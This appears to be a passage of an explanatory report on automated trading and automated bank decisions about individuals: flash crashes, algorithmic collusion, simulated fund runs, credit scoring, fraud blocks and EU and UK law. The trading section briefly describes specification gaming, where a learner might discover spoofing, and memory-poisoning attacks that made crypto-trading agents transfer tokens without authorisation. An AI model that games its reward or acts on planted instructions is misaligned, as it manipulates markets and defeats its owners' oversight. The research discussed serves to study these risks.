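A second reply is that markets also crashed when people did all the trading. In October 1929 prices fell so fast that the ticker, the machine that printed them, ran hours behind, and investors could not tell what their shares were worth. On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index fell 22.6 per cent, still its largest one-day percentage fall. The 1987 crash is a less clear example, because some large funds were using "portfolio insurance", a formula for selling futures as prices fell, much as the algorithm of 2010 sold more as volume rose. Both crashes were deeper and lasted longer than the one in 2010. Human traders therefore do not guarantee an orderly market, though this leaves open whether anyone can stop a disorderly one.

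Automated trading moves so fast that exchanges need automatic pauses. CME's software halted the E-mini within a second of a sudden drop, which no official on a trading floor could have done. However, the pause covered only one contract on one exchange, and shares elsewhere went on falling after the E-mini had begun to recover.

Ordinary investors have the least control. Someone with a standing instruction to sell if a share fell by a tenth might have sold at half price on 6 May 2010, with no chance to reconsider. The exchanges cancelled only trades at prices 60 per cent or more away from those at 2:40 p.m. A sale at 55 per cent below the 2:40 price stood, although the share was probably back near its old price by three o'clock.

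## Trading systems that learn or plan for themselves

The hard blocks that stopped most of Citigroup's mistaken order in 2022 applied to any order above a set size, whether a person or a program had produced it. Such limits matter more when software learns its own way of trading, because its engineers give it a goal and cannot list everything it might do to reach it. A cap on order size still works then, but limits are harder to set on conduct made up of many small, ordinary-looking orders, as when several firms' programs jointly hold a price away from its competitive level or all sell at once.

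### What a firm can know in advance

The pension fund in the earlier example wants to sell 500,000 shares. If its broker uses a fixed rule, such as selling 10 per cent of current volume, the broker can work out from any past day's trading record every order the rule would have sent. But the broker cannot know how the market will respond to those orders, which is how a simple rule did so much damage in the crash of 2010.

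The broker might keep the rule but take its volume forecast from a model trained on several years of data. The broker can measure the model's errors on days left out of training. As long as the model is not updated, it gives the same output for the same inputs. But the broker cannot know how the model will perform on a day unlike any in the data, and may be unable to explain a particular forecast.

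A reinforcement learner works by trial and error, without past examples of the right answer. Engineers give it a set of permitted actions and a numerical reward, such as the price obtained, and it tries actions and repeats those that earn a high reward. The firm chooses the reward, but the system develops its own strategy, which keeps changing if it goes on learning in the market. The Dutch Authority for the Financial Markets (AFM) warns of "specification gaming", in which a system scores well in a way its designers did not intend. AFM's *AI in Capital Markets* (2026) gives the well-known example of a boat-racing program that drove in circles collecting bonus points and never finished the race. In a market, a learner with shares to sell might find that placing buy orders first pushes the price up. This is spoofing, a form of market manipulation, but the reward measures only the sale price.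 The AFM adds that building integrity constraints into the reward may not fully remove such behaviour, and that later training can weaken those constraints.

An AI agent built on a large language model receives its instructions in ordinary language and may have tools such as a news search or an order-entry system. The firm knows the agent's instructions, tools and permissions, but much less about the steps it will take, which can change with what it reads as it works. The AFM describes research in which attackers planted instructions in the stored memory of agents that trade cryptocurrency. The agents could then transfer tokens without authorisation, and the false memory continued to affect their later actions.

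### Learning to hold back

Reinforcement learners that never exchange messages can still earn more than they would under competition. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) demonstrated this in a simulated market. Several speculators know what an asset is worth in each round. They trade alongside "noise traders", who buy and sell for reasons unrelated to the asset's value, and investors who respond to the price but not to information about value. A market maker sets the price. Each speculator is a Q-learning program, which keeps a table of how profitable each action has been in each situation and updates it after every round. The programs remember only the previous round's price and asset value.

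A much simpler, invented market shows why traders can earn more by holding back. Two traders know that a share priced at £100 is worth £112. The price rises by £1 for every 1,000 shares they buy, and both pay the final price.

| What the traders do | Shares each buys | Final price | Profit for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 4,000 | £108 | £16,000 |
| Both hold back | 3,000 | £106 | £18,000 |
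| One breaks ranks | 4,500 and 3,000 | £107.50 | £20,250 and £13,500 |

When both traders buy 4,000 shares, neither can do better by changing only its own order. Both earn more if both buy fewer, but each can then make a single gain of £2,250 by buying extra. If the other trader notices the higher price and both return to 4,000 shares for two rounds, the one who bought extra loses £2,000 in each round, which is more than the gain in total.

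The programs in Dou and colleagues' study learned a pattern of this kind, called a price-trigger strategy. When the price moved far from its usual collusive level, they traded aggressively, which reduced profits for all of them. Nobody had programmed this punishment; it resulted from each program learning which orders earned the most after which prices.

Price triggers work only in certain markets. If noise traders in the invented example buy 1,500 shares while both informed traders hold back, the price also reaches £107.50, and neither informed trader can tell whether noise or a breach by the other caused it. Orders must affect the price clearly enough for the traders to monitor each other, but little enough to leave them a profit. Dou and colleagues prove that rational traders cannot sustain this kind of collusion when noise is high or when the price already follows the asset's value closely.

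The programs still earned collusive profits in those markets, but because of a flaw in how they learned. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial stupidity". Luck affects the profit on large orders more than on small ones. If noise traders push the price up by £3, an order for 4,000 shares earns £12,000 less than expected, while an order for 3,000 earns £9,000 less. After a few bad results, a program stops placing large orders, so it gets no further results to correct its low estimate of their profit. After good results it keeps placing them, and later rounds correct any overestimate. Underestimates therefore last longer, and all the programs end up placing smaller orders. Because they all do so, they all profit.

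The distinction matters for preventing collusion because less noise in a market strengthens collusion through price triggers but weakens collusion through faulty learning. Faulty learning also depends on the "forgetting rate", which determines how fast new results displace old ones. In the simulations, a higher rate increased collusive profits, so an engineer who raised it for technical reasons could unknowingly make a market less competitive.

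Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because it means making a secret agreement, and the researchers themselves say there was no agreement, communication or intent. He has a point about the word, and it matters legally, since competition law traditionally looks for an agreement or communication. But the behaviour in the simulations did harm whatever it is called, because prices carried less information and other investors paid for the speculators' extra profit.

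A firm whose program behaved this way would see good returns and have little reason to intervene. Its pre-trade limits would not stop the program either, because traders who hold back send smaller orders than traders who compete. The loss of control would mainly affect public authorities and other investors. Authorities could see the orders, but they would struggle to show that the prices were uncompetitive, and they would find no messages between the firms.

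### A run on a simulated fund

Learning programs can also coordinate in a way that harms their owners. In *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank (ECB) working paper that gives its authors' own views, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues replaced the investors in a model of a mutual fund with software. The fund has 50 investors with one share each, and 30 of them can choose to redeem now or stay. Each investor who redeems is certain to receive 1, but the fund must sell assets worth 1.25 to make that payment, and the investors who stay bear the loss.

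The return from staying also depends on the strength of the economy, θ, which the researchers varied between 0.4 and 1. If *W* investors redeem, each investor who stays receives:

2θ × (50 − 1.25*W*) / (50 − *W*)

When θ is 0.6, staying pays 1.20 if nobody else redeems, exactly 1 if 20 others do, and 0.79 if all 29 others do, so an investor should do what most of the others do. Redeeming is always better when θ is below 0.5, and staying is always better when it is above about 0.77.

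The researchers ran this game with Q-learning programs, in 25 rounds of 500,000 episodes each, and with a language model, DeepSeek's R1. They called the model separately for each investor and gave every copy the same instructions. They also tested a version with default risk, in which the fund doubles its money with probability θ, and investors who stay get nothing if it fails to. The average return is the same in both versions, so an investor who cares only about averages should behave the same way in both. In another version, each investor received only a private, slightly inaccurate reading of θ.

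| Version of the game | Q-learning programs | Language-model investors |
|---|---|---|
| θ known, no default risk | All redeem below about 0.56 and all stay above it | Divided when θ is between 0.5 and 0.77 |
| θ known, default risk | Most redeem even above 0.77 | Almost the same as without default risk |
| Private readings of θ, no default risk | Some redeem and some stay near the threshold, with too many redeeming when readings are imprecise | Follow the threshold that theory predicts |

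The rush to redeem under default risk comes from the way the programs update their estimates. Each new estimate is nine-tenths of the old one plus one-tenth of the latest result. Suppose θ is 0.8 and a program has correctly learned that staying pays 1.6 on average when nobody else leaves. Five defaults in a row reduce its estimate to 0.94, just below the certain 1 from redeeming. The chance of five in a row is only about one in 3,000, but such runs do occur over 500,000 episodes. The program then redeems and tests staying only through random experiments, which become less frequent as training goes on. If the other 29 investors have left by then, staying does pay only about 1.05, so further experiments do little to correct the mistake.

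*Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a summary for the ECB's research bulletin, contrasts this "lose-lose" outcome with the "win-win" collusion that Dou and colleagues found. Both experiments used Q-learning, so a firm cannot tell from the learning method alone whether its system will coordinate with others, or whether coordination would make or lose money.

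The language-model investors had a different weakness. When θ was 0.6, they correctly calculated the break-even point as 20 redemptions, but their estimates of how many others would redeem differed. This happened even though they were copies of one model with identical instructions and the researchers had set its randomness to zero. Tiny numerical differences between runs were enough to change the answers. A firm that tested such an agent once could not be sure of getting the same decision the next day.

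### What the simulations leave out

Both experiments hold constant many things that change in a real market. The number of traders is fixed, and within each experiment every learner has the same design. New firms cannot enter to undercut a group making comfortable profits, and owners cannot switch off a strategy that keeps losing money. The speculators in the trading experiment know exactly what the asset is worth, which no real trader does. The fund has no manager who could suspend redemptions or charge departing investors a fee. Dou and colleagues describe their study as qualitative and a proof of concept. As of July 2025, the paper had not completed peer review, and the *American Economic Review* had invited them to revise and resubmit it.

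The amount of training is also hard to compare with real trading. If each episode stood for one trading day, 500,000 episodes would take about 2,000 years, and no market keeps the same rules and participants for that long. A market-making program that acts once a second would take 500,000 actions in about a month. The results are therefore more relevant to high-frequency trading than to choosing a pension fund's investments, even though the fund experiment resembles the second task.

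Dou and colleagues consider identical algorithms helpful to collusion but not strictly necessary. Firms might come to use similar algorithms by building on the same underlying models. They also argue that no speculator would choose a superior algorithm, because rivals would respond with better ones until nobody made much profit. This second argument is less convincing, because a firm that gets ahead keeps the gains until the others catch up, and trading firms have spent heavily on short-lived advantages in speed.

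### How much trading software decides today

The Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), an industry-led body that writes standards for wholesale markets, asked practitioners among its members how they use AI. According to FMSB's *AI in Trading* (February 2026), AI that affects prices or orders does not operate with full autonomy. It mostly works as a small part of a larger system, for example by forecasting volume for an algorithm that then splits the order by conventional rules. Ordinary pre-trade limits still apply to the resulting orders. FMSB understands that firms do not use generative AI, which includes language models, for direct trading.

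The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, also found little evidence that generative AI was trading fully autonomously. Its June consultation report, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), adds that firms are exploring agents that could scan news, generate signals and prepare orders. The AFM wrote in April that fully autonomous trading by AI agents was "not widespread". *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026), published in November by the trade outlet Risk.net, reports that traders believe the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships will keep them in work for a while.

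These assessments are not independent, because the FSB and Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, both cite the FMSB review, Breeden in a speech discussed below. FMSB, whose members would have to comply with any new rules, sees no clear need for a separate regulatory framework for AI. Firms would also be reluctant to report trading without human supervision, since European rules require that supervision. The traders know the work at first hand but have their own jobs at stake. Financial supervisors have an incentive to emphasise a growing risk, because it strengthens their case for more powers. The Bank of England and FCA survey of October 2026 is a separate source. It also found that few firms planned to let agents execute trades, though firms were again reporting on themselves.

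Probably no trading system is fully autonomous yet, but a system can fall short of full autonomy and still make decisions that nobody approves individually. In one of FMSB's illustrative cases, a currency dealer uses reinforcement learning to adjust the prices it quotes to clients and to decide how to execute orders, within preset limits. FMSB would not call this fully autonomous, even though nobody approves the individual prices. In the five-role scheme, the dealer's staff are observers. Dou and colleagues note that the SEC has approved a Nasdaq order type that uses reinforcement learning, so systems of this kind have already reached public markets in a limited role.

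The scale of such use is unclear. The AFM reports that its 2023 study found machine learning widespread in algorithmic trading. Anand and colleagues repeat an estimate that algorithmic trading based on machine learning accounts for 60 to 70 per cent of share trading in the United States and other major markets. The estimate does not show whether the learned part decides what to trade or only makes forecasts, such as how active trading will be over the next ten minutes.

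### Breeden's case for market-wide switches

In *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), a speech at the ECB's forum in Sintra on 30 June 2026, the deputy governor argued that today's limited use might soon grow. Agents that react in much the same way to a shared prompt or trigger could make price swings larger when markets are already under stress. Authorities would then have to ask whether the financial system as a whole can observe and contain the agents' actions, as well as whether each firm manages its own models. Breeden suggested studying whether markets need guardrails, comparable to circuit breakers or kill switches, that could limit or stop trading market-wide if faulty AI models caused a meltdown, but she did not propose a rule.

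Figures on suppliers give some support to the claim that agents will be similar. *Artificial intelligence and financial stability* (2026) cites an earlier statement by Breeden that the top three providers supplied 44 per cent of third-party AI models at UK financial firms, up from 18 per cent in 2022. However, third parties supplied only about a third of AI use cases in the Bank of England and FCA's 2024 survey. If the two figures are comparable, the top three supplied roughly a seventh of the total, which covers all uses of AI and not just trading. Having the same supplier also does not guarantee that agents will act alike, since identical copies of one language model disagreed in the fund experiment. The Q-learning programs did act alike, but the researchers had given them the same design and information.

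Shared triggers are easier to document. The AFM reports that in April 2025 an account on X with just over 1,100 followers falsely claimed that President Trump was considering a 90-day pause on tariffs. Within minutes the S&P 500 went from a 4.7 per cent loss to a 3.4 per cent gain, then fell back when the White House denied the story. The AFM treats the episode as an example of algorithms reinforcing one another, but people who read the post also had good reason to buy, and the AFM does not separate their trades from those made by algorithms.

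Agents that share a trigger amplify a fall only if most of them respond by selling. If ten funds each sell £10 million of shares, the market must absorb £100 million. If six sell and four buy, it must absorb only £20 million. The strongest reply to Breeden's argument is that agents may respond differently to the same trigger, and the fund experiment partly supports it. When each Q-learning program received a slightly different reading of the economy, some redeemed and others stayed, so a full run did not develop near the threshold. But that version left out default risk, which had produced the worst runs.

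Variety among models also helps only if the models still behave differently in a crisis. Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, argues that the effect of AI on the whole system depends less on how intelligent each model is than on how varied the agents are, how tightly their decisions are tied to execution and how firms govern them. Gong's market model is theoretical, and the paper does not claim to have validated it. However, the crash of 2010 illustrates the point about governance. Firms with different strategies stopped trading at about the same time when they reached their own risk limits. Similarly, ten firms with different models may all sell if each has set its system to cut risk after a 5 per cent fall.

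Breeden adds that the danger would grow if agents' objectives drifted from their original goals or from public policy. The simulated run happened without such drift, since every program pursued the reward its designers had given it throughout. A firm could therefore contribute to a run even after confirming that its agent still had the right objective.

The AFM wants firms to test for such effects in advance by examining how their models behave when other firms' models react to the same signals. A firm can do this only roughly, because it cannot see its competitors' software. The Bank of England, the Bundesbank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements are experimenting with simulated agents to find out which design features encourage herding.

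A market-wide switch would let public authorities intervene in a way that no single firm can. It would do little against quiet collusion, which can happen without any sudden price movement to trigger the switch. If the switch applied only to AI systems, an exchange would have to know which orders came from them. This would be easier under the AFM's proposal that every agent able to place orders have a named person or company as its sponsor, and that any agent it creates inherit the same status. But stopping only AI market makers would also remove their bids just when sellers needed them.

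A pause may also help less with learning systems than with people, who can use the time to reconsider. A Q-learning program that has learned to redeem will still redeem when the market reopens unless someone has changed its settings. A switch would therefore need staff at each firm who understood the system well enough to correct it before trading resumed, or who could trade without it.

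## Automated bank decisions about individuals

A trading firm usually bears the losses from its own software's mistakes. When a bank's software wrongly refuses a loan or freezes an account, much of the harm falls on a customer who did not choose the system and cannot switch it off. The customer's control depends mainly on being able to see how the bank reached the decision and get the bank to reverse it. People who apply for credit are better able to do both than people whom a bank suspects of fraud.

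### From a credit file to a decision

Suppose Daniel, a delivery driver, applies online for a £6,000 loan to buy a van. The lender combines his answers with his file from a credit reference agency, a company that collects records of people's debts and payments. A model then estimates his probability of default, the chance that he will fall seriously behind on the loan within a set period.

Lenders use several kinds of model, including decision trees and neural networks, but logistic regression is the easiest to follow. It adds up points for and against the applicant and converts the total into a probability of default. In an invented model, every applicant starts at −3.0. Daniel's three years with one employer subtract 0.4, and his five years at one address subtract 0.3. An unpaid phone bill adds 0.7, and a credit card close to its limit adds 0.5. His total, *z*, is −2.5, so his probability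 of default is 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)), or 7.6 per cent.

That figure describes a group. Scoring assumes that a person will behave like others with comparable characteristics, as the Court of Justice of the EU explained in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). The model predicts that 76 of 1,000 people with files like Daniel's will default, but not whether he will be one of them.

The lender turns the probability of default, *p*, into a decision by choosing a cut-off. Suppose it earns £400 if Daniel repays and loses £3,600 if he defaults. It breaks even when *p* × 3,600 equals (1 − *p*) × 400, which happens when *p* is 10 per cent. The lender therefore refuses anyone above 10 per cent. It accepts anyone below 5 per cent, and an underwriter decides on applicants in the referral band between the two.

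| Daniel's file | Total | Probability of default | Who or what settles the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unpaid bill | −3.2 | 3.9% | Software accepts |
| One unpaid bill | −2.5 | 7.6% | An underwriter decides |
| Two unpaid bills | −1.8 | 14.2% | Software refuses |

The cut-offs can change for reasons unrelated to the applicant. If the lender's own borrowing costs rise and its profit on a repaid loan drops to £250, it breaks even at 6.5 per cent. If it then lowers its refusal cut-off to match, the software will refuse Daniel.

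The lender has trouble detecting when it has refused people who would have repaid. If it refuses 1,000 people with a 14.2 per cent probability of default, the model's estimate implies that about 858 of them would have repaid. Because they never receive the loan, the lender's own records can't show that it was wrong about them. It can look at how they repaid other lenders, or accept a small random sample of people it would normally refuse. A lender that does neither may misjudge a whole group for years. The FSB describes a related problem, in which biased outcomes produce new data that influence later decisions and so entrench the bias.

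### How many loans no person decides

The surveys described earlier count AI systems and firms, so they do not show how many loans software decides alone. The available evidence suggests large differences between products.

Automation has gone furthest in small, standard loans. According to the FSB, several banks use AI models to approve or decline applications for credit cards, car loans and higher credit limits. Upstart, a US lending platform, has told investors that it fully automates about nine in ten of its loans, which are mostly unsecured personal loans. This is the company's own measure and covers only loans that were issued, so it does not show how many refusals had human involvement.

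In US mortgage lending, software commonly makes a recommendation and the lender decides. Lenders run many applications through automated underwriting systems supplied by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-backed companies that buy mortgages. Most larger lenders must report to regulators both the system's recommendation and their own decision. These reports can show how often the two differ, but not whether an underwriter who agreed with the system had thought about the case.

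For Germany, the best evidence is a court's finding rather than a statistic. In the Court of Justice of the EU case concerning the credit agency SCHUFA, the German court had found that banks refused a consumer's loan "in almost all cases" when the score was insufficient. This indicates that a bank can keep a person in the process and still let the score determine the outcome.

In Britain, Mills found that retail financial firms mostly keep people involved, though he expects underwriting to become more autonomous by 2030. But nocash.ro's *Allica Bank introduces fully-automated agentic AI loan decisions in minutes* (2026) reports that Allica, a bank for small businesses, has begun live tests of a system that reads e-mailed loan requests, asks for missing information and returns a decision within minutes, with no person involved. Allica believes the system is the first of its kind in commercial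 lending, which suggests that few competitors have one.

Lenders generally reserve their staff for difficult cases. FICO's *Loan Origination Automation*, a sales page by the US credit-scoring company, describes a process in which straightforward applications go through without staff and experts handle complex or risky ones. The magazine International Finance similarly describes loan officers increasingly spending their time on borderline applications and complex deals. A person may therefore be least likely to review the weakest applications, since software can refuse those as easily as it accepts the strongest.

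### How an accurate model stops honest payments

To decide whether to block a payment, a bank's system scores it using details such as the amount, the device, the recipient and the customer's habits. If the score is above a threshold, the bank may ask the customer to confirm the payment in an app, hold it for staff to check or refuse it.

Fraudulent payments are rare, so even an accurate model stops many honest ones. Suppose a bank handles a million payments, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. Its model flags 90 per cent of the fraudulent payments and 1 per cent of the honest ones, so it stops 900 fraudulent payments and 9,990 honest ones. About 92 per cent of the payments it stops are honest, even though it classifies 99 per cent of all payments correctly.

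In general, if *r* is the share of payments that are fraudulent, *s* the share of fraudulent payments the model blocks and *f* the share of honest payments it blocks, the share of blocked payments that are fraudulent is *rs* / (*rs* + (1 − *r*)*f*). Here it is 8.3 per cent. Overall accuracy is a poor guide, because a model that never blocked anything would classify 99.9 per cent of these payments correctly.

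The bank can reduce the number of wrong blocks by raising the threshold, but it then misses more fraud.

| Threshold | Fraudulent payments stopped | Honest payments stopped | Honest share of all blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 950 | 29,970 | 97% |
| Medium | 900 | 9,990 | 92% |
| High | 700 | 999 | 59% |

The best threshold depends on whose costs the bank counts. If each missed fraud costs the bank £200 and each wrong block costs it £5 in phone calls and lost business, the high threshold is cheapest, at about £65,000, compared with £70,000 for the medium one. If a wrong block costs the bank only £1, the medium threshold is cheapest, at about £30,000 compared with £61,000 for the high one, but it stops ten times as many honest payments. Neither calculation includes harm to customers, such as missing a train because a payment was blocked, unless the bank chooses to add it.

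Since October 2024, UK banks have had to refund up to £85,000 to most people whom fraudsters trick into sending money, with the sending and receiving banks sharing the cost. This protects victims, but it also makes missed fraud more expensive for banks, which gives them a reason to block more payments.

### Frozen and closed accounts

A declined payment is often easy to retry, but a frozen account can leave a person without wages or rent money. Banks freeze an account when they suspect its holder of fraud or money laundering, or think criminals are using it as a "mule" account to move stolen money. Software typically raises the alert and staff investigate, though some banks have let the software freeze accounts itself.

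UK law limits what a bank can tell a customer while it investigates. If the bank suspects that money comes from crime, it must report this to the National Crime Agency, and staff who tell the customer about the report can commit an offence. When the bank asks the agency for consent to release the money, the agency has seven working days to object. If it objects, the bank must wait a further 31 days, which a court can extend. The secrecy is meant to keep criminals from being warned and moving the money, but an innocent customer who isn't told what the bank suspects can't correct it.

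The customer can complain to the bank, which usually has 15 business days to answer a complaint about payments, and can then take the case to the Financial Ombudsman Service for free. The ombudsman can order the bank to put things right and pay compensation, but the customer's rent may be due long before the case is decided. For account contracts made since 28 April 2026, UK banks must generally give 90 days' notice and specific reasons before they close an account. There are exceptions for suspected serious crime, so many of the customers who most want to know the reason may not be told.

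In December 2022, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) found that Wells Fargo had frozen more than a million customers' accounts because a faulty automated filter had flagged deposits as possible fraud. Customers lost access to all their money at the bank for at least two weeks on average, although the bank had less harmful options. Earlier that year, the CFPB and another regulator fined Bank of America $225 million over its handling of unemployment benefits during the pandemic. A faulty fraud program had automatically frozen people's benefit accounts, and the bank had given them little recourse when there was no fraud.

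These cases came to light because regulators investigated, so they can't show how often other banks wrongly freeze accounts. In February 2024 the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee published figures showing that eight banks had closed more than 140,000 business accounts in a year, about 2.7 per cent of the total. The figures do not separate mistakes from justified closures, or closures that began with a software alert from those that began with an employee. Complaint numbers can miss wrongful freezes, because a customer who regains access after three days may not complain.

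### What banks automate and what they leave to staff

Case studies that the FSB collected for its 2026 consultation report show where some banks draw the line between software and staff.

| System | What the software does | What staff decide |
|---|---|---|
| Credit card and car loan models at several banks | Approves or declines applications and requests for higher limits | Nothing in the individual cases that the model settles |
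| Assistant for business lending at a medium-sized regional bank | Extracts financial data, drafts the credit proposal and looks for signs of fraud | Whether to approve the loan |
| Early-warning model at a large regional bank | Flags business borrowers whose cash flow is getting worse | Whether to offer the borrower new terms |
| Fraud agent at a large international bank | Identifies new fraud patterns and writes rules to detect them | Whether each rule takes effect |

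The business-lending assistant cut the time to produce a preliminary credit proposal from more than a day to 15 minutes. It extracted financial data with just over 80 per cent accuracy, and credit approvers rated more than 70 per cent of its text as valuable reference material. An approver who relied on an unchecked proposal could therefore base the decision on wrong figures. The bank also says the system matched manual review at finding inconsistent data and possible fraud in every test case, but the case study does not give the number of cases.

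The early-warning model identified, at least three months ahead, more than 95 per cent of the business loans that went bad in 2022. The bank also reports that over 80 per cent of flagged borrowers avoided default after it contacted them, but many of them may have done so anyway. If the model flagged 1,000 firms and only 200 were heading for default, 80 per cent would have avoided it without any help. To measure how much contacting borrowers helped, the bank would need to compare them with similar firms it had not contacted.

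At the international bank, the fraud agent has helped to write or update three-quarters of the rules for detecting card fraud, and the bank's fraud analysts approve every new rule. In the five-role scheme, the analysts are approvers, but of rules, not payments. One approved rule may stop thousands of payments that nobody reviews, but an analyst can first test a proposed rule on past payments and reject it if it would stop too many legitimate ones.

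The bank's fraud losses fell by more than 20 per cent in the first half of its 2026 financial year, compared with a year earlier. The case study gives no figure for legitimate payments blocked over the same period. As the threshold example shows, a bank can reduce fraud losses by blocking more payments, so the fall in losses does not prove that the agent improved detection.

A digital bank in the same report matches customers' faces and also compares the backgrounds of their identity photographs to find accounts that one criminal group may control. Several customers photographed in front of the same wall may be part of a fraud ring, but they could also live in the same hostel. A customer would be unlikely to guess that the background of their photograph had caused the alert.

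The FSB accepts less explainable models for some kinds of fraud detection if they predict better, and suggests more explainable ones for credit decisions. It also suggests that firms give customers ways to appeal against automated loan refusals. These practices are voluntary, so a customer's enforceable rights depend on national and EU law.

### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make these decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest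 the decision.

The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. If Daniel lived in the EU and software refused him at 14.2 per cent, he could ask for a person to review the refusal. A single declined card payment probably does not affect anyone significantly enough to qualify, but a long account freeze might.

The SCHUFA case concerned a loan decision in which one company calculated the score and another decided whether to lend. A lender refused a loan to a woman, identified as OQ, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to delete entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

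If that argument had succeeded, OQ could not have obtained an explanation from anyone. SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain the score because it had made no decision, and the lender could not have explained it because lenders generally don't know how an agency calculates its scores. The Court of Justice of the EU ruled in December 2023 that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if the person affected never invokes it.

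The ruling's reach depends on how lenders use the scores. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, points out that the court relied on the German court's finding about how banks used them. An agency whose clients often lend to people with low scores could argue that its scores are not decisions. The case also shows how slow a remedy through the courts can be. OQ complained to the data protection authority in October 2018 and waited more than five years for a ruling on a point of law. By then SCHUFA said it had already erased the disputed score.

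### What the customer can find out

A second case concerned what a useful explanation contains. An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her not creditworthy. In 2019 an Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not explained the score adequately. It had told her only that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and the information it provided even suggested that her credit was good.

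In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU recognised a right to an explanation that the person can understand and that shows which personal data the company used and how. A court-appointed expert had proposed that Dun & Bradstreet give the customer the formula, the value it gave her for each factor and a list of scores covering a year, so that she could check the result. The Court held that a complex formula or a description of every step would not satisfy the right. If the company claims that part of the answer is a trade secret, it must give that information to an authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's, as MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports.

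The judges suggested that it may be enough to tell the person how much different data would have changed the result. Daniel's explanation could be one sentence saying that without the unpaid phone bill, his estimated risk would have been 3.9 per cent and the lender would have accepted him. He would then know what to dispute, but he would not know whether the model was fair to people like him, and he could not check that the company had described its model truthfully.

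US law gives refused applicants a right to reasons but not to human review, and lenders have no general duty to reconsider. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its main regulation, a lender must notify an applicant of a refusal within 30 days of receiving a complete application. It must give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. Stating that the applicant "failed to achieve a qualifying score" is not enough. These duties apply whether a person or a program made the decision, so a lender cannot avoid them by adding an employee to the process.

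### Changes to the law

Britain has relaxed its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose provisions on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, organisations no longer need one of the three old exceptions to make most significant decisions by software alone. They must tell people about such decisions and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome, but people have lost much of the protection that applied without a challenge. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one without meaningful human involvement, so the rules would still apply to a lender whose employee signed every refusal without reading it.

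The European Commission proposed a smaller change in November 2025, which would rewrite Article 22 as a list of permitted cases. The draft would also make clear that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. Lenders could then more easily justify automatic refusals as part of handling applications, but applicants would keep their right to human intervention.

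EU governments agreed their position on the wider package on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* describes changes to other parts of the GDPR, such as a longer deadline for reporting data breaches. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that negotiations cannot begin until the European Parliament agrees its own position. The existing Article 22 therefore still applies.

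Another EU law, the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, will soon matter more in consumer lending. Member states must apply it from 20 November 2026. If a credit assessment involves automated processing, the consumer can ask for an explanation, give their point of view and request a review of the decision by a person. The word "involves" extends these rights to applicants in the referral band, for whom a lender could argue that Article 22 does not apply because an underwriter made the final decision.

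The EU's AI Act classes systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, which adds duties for the firms that build and use them. Developers will have to manage risks, check data quality, keep technical documentation and design the systems so that people can oversee them. Lenders will have to assess the effects on fundamental rights before using them. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment adopted in June postponed them to 2 December 2027. The category excludes systems that detect financial fraud, so the Act will do much less for a customer with a frozen account.

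### Does automation make lending fairer?

The strongest argument for automated lending is that it removes the discretion that lets prejudice affect a decision. In *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access* (2024), Howell, Kuchler and colleagues studied the Paycheck Protection Program, through which the US government backed loans to small businesses during the pandemic. Private lenders chose which firms to serve but bore no credit risk. Black-owned firms obtained these loans mainly from automated online lenders, especially in areas with more racial hostility. Traditional banks lent more to Black-owned firms after they automated their loan processing.

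This is good evidence that removing people from the process can reduce unequal treatment. It is weaker evidence for credit scoring, because the lenders did not need to predict who would default. The study also found that automation helped partly by making small loans worthwhile and letting banks reach more areas, benefits that come from cheaper processing rather than better judgement.

*Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2022) found that Black and Latino borrowers in the US paid higher interest rates than others on mortgages that carried equivalent risk for the lender. For the most common type of mortgage in the study, the gap was similar at online lenders and other lenders, but for some federally insured loans it was smaller at online lenders. A lender that removes the loan officer can therefore still charge some groups more, for example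 because its pricing responds to how likely people are to shop around.

More accurate models may also benefit some groups less than others. *Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) uses US mortgage data to compare a traditional model of mortgage default with a machine-learning one. Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from the switch. A flexible model detects differences between borrowers that a simple one misses, so it lowers the estimated risk for some people and raises it for others. The researchers calculated these effects with a model of the credit market, not by observing lenders that made the change.

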